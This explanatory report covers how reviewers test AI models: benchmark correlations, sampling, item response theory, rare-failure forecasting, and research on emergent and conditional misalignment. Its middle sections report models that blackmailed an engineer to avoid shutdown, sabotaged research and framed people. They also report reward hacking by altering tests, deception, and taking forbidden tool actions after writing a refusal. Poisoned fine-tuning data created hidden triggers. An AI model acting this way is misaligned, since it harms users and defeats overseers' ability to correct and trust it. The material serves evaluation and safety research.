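Even a strong correlation between two tests can leave too much uncertainty for a reviewer. If the correlation is r, knowing the score on one test reduces the spread of likely scores on the other to √(1 − r²) of its original size. At a correlation of 0.9, this is √0.19, or about 44%. If scores on the second test have a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction errors still have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The table gives the result for several correlations, with a range that should include the true score 95% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve.

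| Correlation | Remaining standard deviation | 95% range around the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 8.9 points | ±17.4 points |
| 0.73 | 6.8 points | ±13.4 points |
| 0.90 | 4.4 points | ±8.5 points |
| 0.99 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 points |

At a correlation of 0.9, a model with a predicted score of 90% might score anywhere from 81.5% to 98.5%, so its failure rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 18.5%. This prediction is good enough to decide which models are worth testing further, but it cannot show that a dangerous cell has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

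The correlation also depends on which models the researchers compare. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. A buyer today chooses among a few leading models whose scores are much closer together. In the example above, the predictable part of the scores has a standard deviation of 9 points. If it were only 3 points among the leading models, and the prediction errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.9 to about 0.57.

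Factor analysis also uses only the differences between models. If every model gave the same wrong answer about mixing bleach and ammonia, that question would add nothing to any correlation, however dangerous the answer was. An average score also doesn't identify the questions a model gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Someone with only that figure would have to predict the same chance of success on an easy problem as on a hard one, even though the model would probably solve the easy one.

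### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that can solve very hard problems are also dependable on easy ones. It has 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and to pass a group, a model has to answer all four correctly and do so consistently when asked again.

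The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They had the ability to solve every group when given several tries, but on average they consistently passed only 85.8% of the groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). One weaker model consistently passed only 18.6% of the groups, though it could solve nearly all of them with several tries.

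Arithmetic explains part of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time would succeed on four independent attempts in a row only about 89% of the time. A low score for consistency therefore need not come from a separate defect, though it still matters to a user who relies on the model every day.

The test also makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that people would find shocking. The results still show that a model that does well on hard problems can be unreliable on easy ones.

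### Do the errors show reviewers where to look?

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with mistakes in text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of all wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects.

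Errors are less concentrated in questions with images than the 73% figure suggests, because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. If the models attempted every question equally often, they made about twice as many errors per question with images as without. A reviewer with limited time should spend more of it on questions with images, but a reviewer who checked only those would miss up to about a quarter of the errors.

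The case for a general factor also had the least support on spatial tasks, since Ilić and Gignac didn't test them. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) filled some of this gap by giving 39 models visual tests designed for people. The best model scored 55.9%. Models generally did well on memory and badly on tasks that required them to picture shapes or work out spatial relationships. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the index's single scale with four to account for this kind of unevenness.

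If many models share the same weaknesses, reviewers could save work by knowing what to test before they see a new model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual reasoning tasks by cause. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. The causes also varied predictably with the kind of task. On questions about whether someone could reach an object, for example, models most often misjudged size and fit.

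*HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weak spots. All eight of the models it first tested failed the same 16% of its 2,876 questions in all three runs, including 62% of the counting questions. A reviewer could therefore reasonably test counting in any new model that accepts images. A model that counts poorly might miscount tablets in a photograph, people in a crowd or boxes in a warehouse, so one set of counting tests could warn of problems in many subject areas.

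Knowing that models share a weakness isn't enough to predict which questions a particular model will get wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July on 85 questions that require repeated close looking, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. People averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite being strong at reasoning and coding. Each model answered few questions correctly, and those questions overlapped only weakly with the ones the other models got right.

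Overall rank is also an unreliable guide to particular visual skills. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but was behind Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in color perception. A pharmacy that wants a model to identify tablets by color and count them would do well to test those two skills first. It would need to test the model it plans to use, with photographs of its own tablets.

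## Does good or bad conduct in one setting carry over to others?

Tests of color perception and counting would show what a model can do with the pharmacy's photographs, but not whether it will report that a photograph is too blurred to read or guess instead. A model may be able to do either, and it may have learned to report the problem in some settings and to guess in others.

### Do more capable models behave better?

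If more capable models also behaved better, reviewers could infer good conduct from ordinary benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores on 12 ability benchmarks into one number, which captured about 71% of the variation in those scores. They calculated the rank correlation between this number and the models' scores on tests that researchers use to measure safety. On these tests a higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

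| What the test measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written attempts to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

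A model can do well on the test of moral considerations by knowing what people think is wrong. The last two tests measure how the model behaves, and more capable models did worse on them. So a model could know that flattery misleads people and still flatter them.

Even two halves of one test can measure different things. BBQ is a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Scores had a correlation of 0.77 with ability on the questions where the text supplied the answer, since the model only had to read carefully, and −0.37 on those where the text was ambiguous. Ren and colleagues complain that prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, have presented results from the easier half, where the text supplies the answer, as evidence of safety.

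They also warn against assuming that all tests of knowledge track ability and that no tests of behavior do, so researchers have to check each test. The models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have trained against flattery, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. The correlations also compare models with one another, so they can't show whether a model that resists flattery in one setting resists it in others. Researchers can study that more directly by changing a model's conduct in one setting and checking whether its conduct changes in others.

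### Misconduct that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

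Two control experiments helped to explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues trained some models to answer the same requests with secure code, and others on the same insecure code but with users who gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither kind of model became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the cause was not programming practice or insecure code by itself. They suggested that the apparent motive mattered, because slipping flawed code to a user who trusts the model suggests bad intentions, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

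Other bad habits also carry over to new settings, often at rates that would be hard to miss. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. The researchers asked each model 168 questions outside its fine-tuning area, eight times each. The models gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively.

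In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including law, mathematics and car maintenance. Each set of incorrect answers made the model misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

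Wang and colleagues also found the effect without giving the model bad answers to copy. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out its own answers and a grader scores them. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, misalignment again spread beyond the subject of the training.

The results can be sensitive to details of the data, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but differences in answer length explained much of the apparent improvement. They could still make models misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, but they consider this misalignment more brittle than earlier work implied.

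### A possible cause inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns, called features. People can often recognize what a feature responds to. Out of 2.1 million features, the researchers selected 1,000 that had become more active in the misaligned models. They strengthened these features in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave, and weakened them in the misaligned models to see which improved those models' conduct.

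Of the ten features with the strongest influence, the most powerful responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. In their experiments, changes in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones.

Their explanation is that a model first trains on a large body of text, where it learns to imitate many kinds of character, including some that would readily give bad advice. Later training on bad advice makes those characters more prominent, and the model picks up their other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models that anyone can download, and linked them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as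 much as 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained models had changed internally in nearly the same direction.

A shared cause like this would save reviewers a lot of work, because a small but varied test would probably reveal it. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 27% of a broad set of questions, and a reviewer checks its answers to ten of those questions, chosen at random. The chance that all ten are acceptable is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%. At five minutes per answer, the reviewer would very probably catch the problem in less than an hour, even if none of the questions concerned the subject in which the model had learned to misbehave.

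A reviewer's questions need to cover different kinds of conduct. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a misaligned model can still refuse openly harmful requests. A reviewer who asked only for help with crimes might therefore pass a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

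### Misconduct that appears only in some settings

In most of these experiments, the models learned from bad examples alone. Ordinary training data is more likely to have a few bad examples mixed with many good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues found that this can produce misconduct that is much harder to detect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes without fish.

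They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no misaligned answers. They also asked versions of the questions that mentioned fish or the sea. The model behaved well when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Asking how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry produced misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

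Repeating the general questions would not have helped. By the rule of three, 800 clean answers put the failure rate on those eight questions below about 0.4%, but this limit does not apply to questions about fishing trips. The ten-question test described above works only if the misconduct appears across the full range of questions.

Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples, the model gave misaligned answers to the general questions less than 0.4% of the time. That rose to 25% when they told it to format its answers as a Python string, a way of writing text inside a program. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with this formatting was still 22%.

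Retraining a misaligned model on good examples can leave the same gap. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to about 0.1%, and that a similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then behaved well on the general questions, but when they asked for Python formatting, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that request. That rate is low, but a developer who tested the model only on the general questions would think the retraining had worked better than it had.

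Training on good examples can also make a model's conduct worse in one area. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports this in four small models, mainly when the test and the training covered the same area. One, a version of Llama, gave misaligned responses on 31% of privacy tests after training on good examples about privacy, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. The researchers warn that a general alignment test might miss such localized damage.

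*Reward hacking* gives another reason to distrust a single test. A model reward hacks when it gets credit for a task without really doing it, for example by altering a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive, made up more facts and was more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active.

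In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its own models. Dubiński and colleagues report that after the researchers tried to correct a model with training based on human feedback, it still misbehaved in some contexts but not others. A reviewer who tested only the contexts where the correction had worked would have concluded that the problem was gone.

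### Good conduct in chat and bad conduct with tools

For many reviewers, the most important difference between settings is whether the model is talking or acting. In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put AI agents from several companies in fictional dilemmas. The agents sometimes did serious harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this.

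They considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But when Claude acted as an agent, it seemed to treat the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave as an AI in such a story might.

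*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the difference because it compares models' responses to identical prompts with and without tools. Models that fully refused a request in text sometimes carried out the forbidden action when they had a tool for it. In some cases, a model wrote something like a refusal and took the action anyway. The researchers' explanation is that training on conversations shapes what a model writes but doesn't directly govern which tools it uses.

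A long run of chats without a failure might show that a model rarely misbehaves in chat, but a reviewer who sampled only chat could still draw the wrong conclusion about how it behaves elsewhere. In three of Anthropic's dilemmas, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Anthropic designed the dilemmas to tempt the model, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary agent work. But the result shows that a model can need testing with tools even after it has done well in thousands of chats.

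### What kind of training carries over?

Reviewers could check fewer settings if developers knew how to train good conduct that holds in all of them. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same three dilemmas. The table gives approximate results, with the amount of training text in tokens.

| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
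| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of correct behavior had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the AI reasoned about its ethics worked much better. Chats in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked just as well as the reasoning examples with about 1/28 as much text, although they involved no tools and the AI did not face the dilemma itself.

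The quality of the advice seems to have been essential. Claude produced it by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Training on the advice chats also led to better results on a broader automated audit, which covered behavior unlike the three dilemmas. When a model was trained on similar dilemmas, its score on them was a poorer guide to its wider conduct. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. A near-perfect score can therefore mean that a model behaves well in general, or only that its developer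 trained it on something very like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none were specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers are unsure why these methods work so well. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they do not claim that the methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

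More varied training also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations that contained harmful requests, added descriptions of tools and varied the background instructions. The tools weren't useful for the requests, and the model never had to act on its own, but its conduct in the dilemmas still improved faster than with the plain conversations. This is consistent with their view that the original problem was a lack of coverage. It also suggests that a developer can sometimes close a gap in coverage without training on every task an agent might do.

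Other researchers have found fixes that carry over between tests of the same problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, working on one at a time. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging for a reviewer who has tested for deception in one format and wants to know about another. It gives less reason to expect that a model trained to stop deceiving people will also stop flattering them.

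Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, gave a more pessimistic assessment in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post explains the team's choice of research and presents no experiment comparable to those in *Teaching Claude Why*.

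The two accounts are mostly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues searched for training methods that carry over and found some, although the obvious method they tried first did not. Lindsey was describing how such training usually turns out. The accounts differ more in how far they encourage relying on character training. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching Claude about its constitution, which is an attempt to shape its character, worked well beyond the training examples, but this result came from older models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey wrote seven months later, after Anthropic had investigated several incidents in which Claude misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems. A reviewer should therefore not accept a description of a developer's training methods as evidence of good conduct in settings that nobody has tested.

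### When is one setting evidence about another?

Suppose a hospital has tested a model that answers patients' questions and now wants to use it as an agent that books appointments. The good results are more likely to carry over if the test was unlike the model's training, because the model has then applied what it learned to something new at least once. If the developer trained it on similar questions, the results may be as narrow as Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate. The hospital usually has to ask the developer to find out which is true.

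The hospital should also consider whether both jobs call for the same kind of conduct. Tests of whether the chatbot admits uncertainty are relevant to whether the agent will admit it isn't sure which Dr. Patel a patient means. They are less relevant to whether it will ignore an instruction hidden in an email.

Small differences between the two products can also affect a model's conduct. Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one of Anthropic's dilemmas when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Many companies give their assistants their own names, and few would see this as a reason to retest the model. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered questions about their values differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what "Claude" thinks, and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5.

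A reviewer can check for such effects by asking the same questions under different conditions. The hospital could try 30 questions with and without tools, under its own instructions, with its own name for the assistant and in the formats its software uses. Six versions of each question would produce 180 responses, which would take 15 hours to judge at five minutes each. The earlier results become better evidence about the new product if the model's conduct stays the same, and any change shows the hospital which condition to investigate.

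This method finds only the cues that someone thinks to include, and some are very hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues tested *inoculation prompting*, a technique that Anthropic has used in training its own models. During training, the model is given an instruction that accounts for the bad behavior, which is meant to make it less likely to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This reduced misalignment when the instruction was absent. But the model also gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI", an instruction that a well-meaning company might use.

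Knowing what is in the training data can make the search easier. Someone who knew about the poisoned fish recipes would think to ask about fishing trips. Internal measurements may help when nobody knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still passed their test of general questions. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on 5% insecure code misbehaved when they asked for Python formatting. Together, these separate experiments suggest that the feature might warn of misconduct that general questions miss. Zhang and colleagues were able to predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Such predictions might help reviewers choose what to ask.

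Such measurements cannot yet replace testing. Wang and colleagues knew what misconduct they were looking for, and they could compare the same model before and after brief training. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. Better methods would be especially useful now, because reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For now, the hospital would have to test the booking agent directly for the most serious mistakes, such as sending a patient's records to the wrong person.

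## How far can sampling and automated testing reduce the work?

A hospital with one booking agent can test directly for the agent's worst possible mistakes, but a developer whose model covers the 600 pairs of subject and language in the earlier example has much more to check. To save labor, the developer can test some of the pairs and estimate how the model does on the rest, or have other models write the tests and judge the results.

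### Predicting an unchecked cell

Suppose reviewers pick k cells at random, run n trials in each, and use the average failure rate to predict the rate in a cell they haven't checked. The prediction error then has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of

T(1 + 1/k) + S/(kn)

Here T is the variance of the true failure rates across cells. S is the variance of a single trial within a cell, which comes from chance in which questions come up and how the model answers them.

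The formula adds up three sources of error. The unchecked cell may differ from the average cell, which contributes T. The k checked cells may be better or worse than average as a group, which contributes T/k. Chance variation in the trials contributes S/(kn). Running more trials per cell reduces only the third term, while checking more cells reduces the second and third. Sampling other cells doesn't reduce the first term, so the variance can't fall below T.

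The table shows the standard deviation of the prediction error when the average failure rate is 5%. The hours assume five minutes per answer.

| How much true failure rates vary between cells (standard deviation) | 30 cells, 30 trials each (75 hours) | 300 cells, 100 trials each (2,500 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 points | 4.1 points | 4.0 points |

Whether sampling is practical depends mostly on how much the cells differ. If they are very similar, 75 hours of work gives a good prediction, but another 2,425 hours hardly help when the cells differ a lot.

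Reviewers can estimate T from the cells they check. The observed failure rates have a variance of T + S/n, so subtracting S/n leaves T. With 30 trials per cell, chance alone would give the rates in this example a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If the observed standard deviation is 5.6 points, the standard deviation of the true rates is about 4 points.

This estimate can be badly wrong when a few cells are much worse than the rest. In the earlier example of 599 perfect cells and one that failed 60% of the time, a random sample of 30 cells would miss the bad one 95% of the time. The reviewers would then see no failures and estimate T as zero.

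They can also reduce T by using what they know about a cell. If a model's failure rate depends largely on the language, a prediction for Swahili should start from other results in Swahili. If language explains three quarters of T, the remaining standard deviation falls by half, from 4 points to 2. Li and colleagues used a sentence-matching test to predict how well training in English carries over to other languages, and that test could also help reduce T.

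### Finding the bad cells

Often the average matters less than whether any cell is unacceptably bad. If B of the 600 cells are bad, the chance that the first randomly chosen cell is good is (600 − B)/600. If it is, the chance that the second is also good is (599 − B)/599, and so on. Multiplying the first k of these fractions gives the chance that a sample of k cells misses every bad one.

| Bad cells among 600 | Cells to check for a 95% chance of including at least one |
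|---|---|
| 60 | 28 |
| 6 | 235 |
| 1 | 570 |

Sampling is therefore good for finding widespread problems but poor for ruling out an isolated one. These numbers also assume that reviewers always recognize a bad cell when they check it. But a cell that fails 1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of passing 100 trials. If reviewers recognize a bad cell only 80% of the time, they have a 20% chance of missing a single bad cell even if they check all 600.

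Finding one bad cell is also much easier than finding all of them. A sample of 235 cells would include, on average, between two and three of the six bad ones. Reviewers would have to check 595 cells to have a 95% chance of including all six.

Reviewers can do much better than random sampling if the bad cells have something in common. Suppose a model does badly in all 20 subjects in one language. A random sample needs 83 cells for a 95% chance of including at least one of those 20, but a sample with one cell from each of the 30 languages is certain to include one. Once reviewers found it, they would also know where to look for the other 19. A failure is difficult to find when it is confined to one subject in one language for no reason that anyone would guess.

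### Sampling by use and by severity

Reviewers can draw questions from actual use instead of giving every cell the same chance of selection. A cell with 10% of the requests then gets about 10% of the trials. This directly estimates how often users meet a failure, and it avoids testing combinations that nobody tries.

Sampling from past use misses whatever is rare or new. Language models answer billions of requests a day, so even a cell too rare to turn up in the sample may get tens of thousands of them. Past use also provides little information about a tool that the developer has just added. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that attackers may change their requests in response to the model, and that users may take a more capable model into new settings.

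A team can also test more heavily where a failure would do the most harm. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and the team can run 1,000 trials. If it samples requests in proportion to use, about ten will be dangerous, and even if the model answers all ten well, its failure rate on dangerous requests could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If the team instead divides the trials equally between dangerous and ordinary requests, 500 good answers to dangerous requests lower this limit to 0.6%. The limit for ordinary requests, if all those answers are good too, rises only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

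The team then has to weight the results before it reports an average. If the model fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of dangerous ones, the average in the equally divided sample is 6%. But users would see a failure in about 2.1% of requests, because 99% of their requests are ordinary.

Sampling by severity neglects mild failures that reach many people, such as a chatbot giving thousands of users the wrong voting deadline. It also depends on someone's judgment of what is dangerous, so it gives little protection against unexpected harms. A team that has the resources would benefit from reserving some of its trials for a random sample of all cells.

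### Shorter benchmarks

Reviewers can also ask fewer questions within each test. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, found that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000. They used *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ gets a question right is

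P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The question's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Researchers estimate both numbers from the answers of models that have already taken the full test. The information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to a²P(1 − P), which is largest when P, the model's chance of answering correctly, is 50%. If a = 2, a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides about 100 times as much information as one whose b is three lower, which the model almost always gets right.

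An *adaptive test* uses this to choose each question based on the previous answers, as some human exams do. The advantage over random choice is largest in very short tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) measured how far each method's ranking of models was from the correct one. Adaptive choice was closer than random choice by an average of 9.9 places with 10 questions, but by only 0.8 with 500.

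Much of the saving comes simply from asking fewer questions, even when they are chosen at random. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a bank of 2,815 medical questions. To reach a reliability of 0.90, random choice needed 89 questions, about 3% of the bank, and the adaptive test needed 58 on average.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks. One of them, AIR-Bench 2024, has 5,694 requests in 314 categories of risk. Six adaptively chosen requests ranked new models almost as the whole benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random requests. On four other benchmarks, the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.90 with between 4% and 20% of the questions, though on one of these, random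 choice did just as well. On the sixth, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 after 3,000 questions, while random choice reached it with about 556.

A safety reviewer needs more than a correct ranking. Six requests leave at least 308 of the 314 categories untested, and six safe answers alone would be compatible with a failure rate of 39%. When building fixed short tests, Spagliardi and colleagues also dropped questions on which nearly all models agreed. Like factor analysis, these tests therefore miss any dangerous answer that every model gives. The researchers acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, and that sorting answers into safe and unsafe discards information about how harmful they are.

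Evaluators also have to run the full test on many models before they can shorten it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a new benchmark may not have the bank of rated questions this requires. Newer methods need less data. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), for example, describes a way to predict scores from earlier models' stored responses, even if those models answered different questions.

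### Do the predictions hold for better models?

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) raise the most serious objection in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, asking each new model at most 50 questions. In one experiment, they chose the old and new models at random from the same group. In another, they used the worst half of the models to predict the scores of the best 30%, which is closer to what a developer faces with a new model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

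| Method | Old and new models similar | New models better |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression from 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| A *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression uses the old models' results to estimate how scores on the 50 questions relate to full scores. It worked very well for similar models but very badly for better ones. On the better models, the *tinyBenchmarks* method lost its advantage but did not fail as badly as the regression.

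The corrected average was the only method that still beat plain random sampling on average. It starts with the new model's score on the 50 questions and uses predictions only to adjust for how those questions differ from the rest. If the predictions suggest that the 50 questions are 2 points harder than the others, the estimate goes up by about 2 points. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier, but this effect shrinks as the sample grows. But the gain was modest. Asking 100 random questions instead of 50 reduced the error for better models to 3.1 points, without data from other models.

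Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, report more hopeful results for predicting a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on others. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found, like the factor studies described earlier, that very few underlying numbers account for most of the differences in scores. They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from models released before each one. The median error was 4.83 points when they knew five of a new model's scores and 2.57 points when they knew ten.

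These errors look smaller than they are because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count the known scores as perfect predictions. Some models had only slightly more than 20 scores, so ten known scores could be almost half the total. The method could still help a developer decide which benchmarks to run first. When two models' true scores differed by at least 5 points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Running a predictable benchmark can still show where a model fails, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't suggest that it is unnecessary.

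### Forecasting rare failures

Predicting an average score doesn't help much with a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests. By the rule of three, 900 requests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 300. Jones and colleagues try to learn more from the same 900 requests by measuring how close the model came to failing on each one.

Researchers can estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each request. A model that refuses a request nearly every time may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving useful instructions for making a poison. Researchers can measure this chance by sending the same request many times. If they can see the probabilities that the model assigns to words, they can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, which takes much less computation.

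Jones and colleagues then look at the worst requests in the test. They convert each request's probability of a harmful answer, p, to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. The statistics of extreme values suggests that, for many kinds of data, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

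For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The natural logarithm of that chance rises from −9.2 to −6.9, a quarter closer to zero. If each further tenfold increase in requests cuts the remaining distance to zero by a quarter, the worst request in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. A developer could predict this without having observed any harmful answers.

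Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, which went down to 100 requests, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must often have been large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is worse than being too high because it could make a developer overconfident.

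The method also worked fairly well when Jones and colleagues varied a model's background instructions and asked whether it would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. But those were multiple-choice questions, and a model may not act the way it answers.

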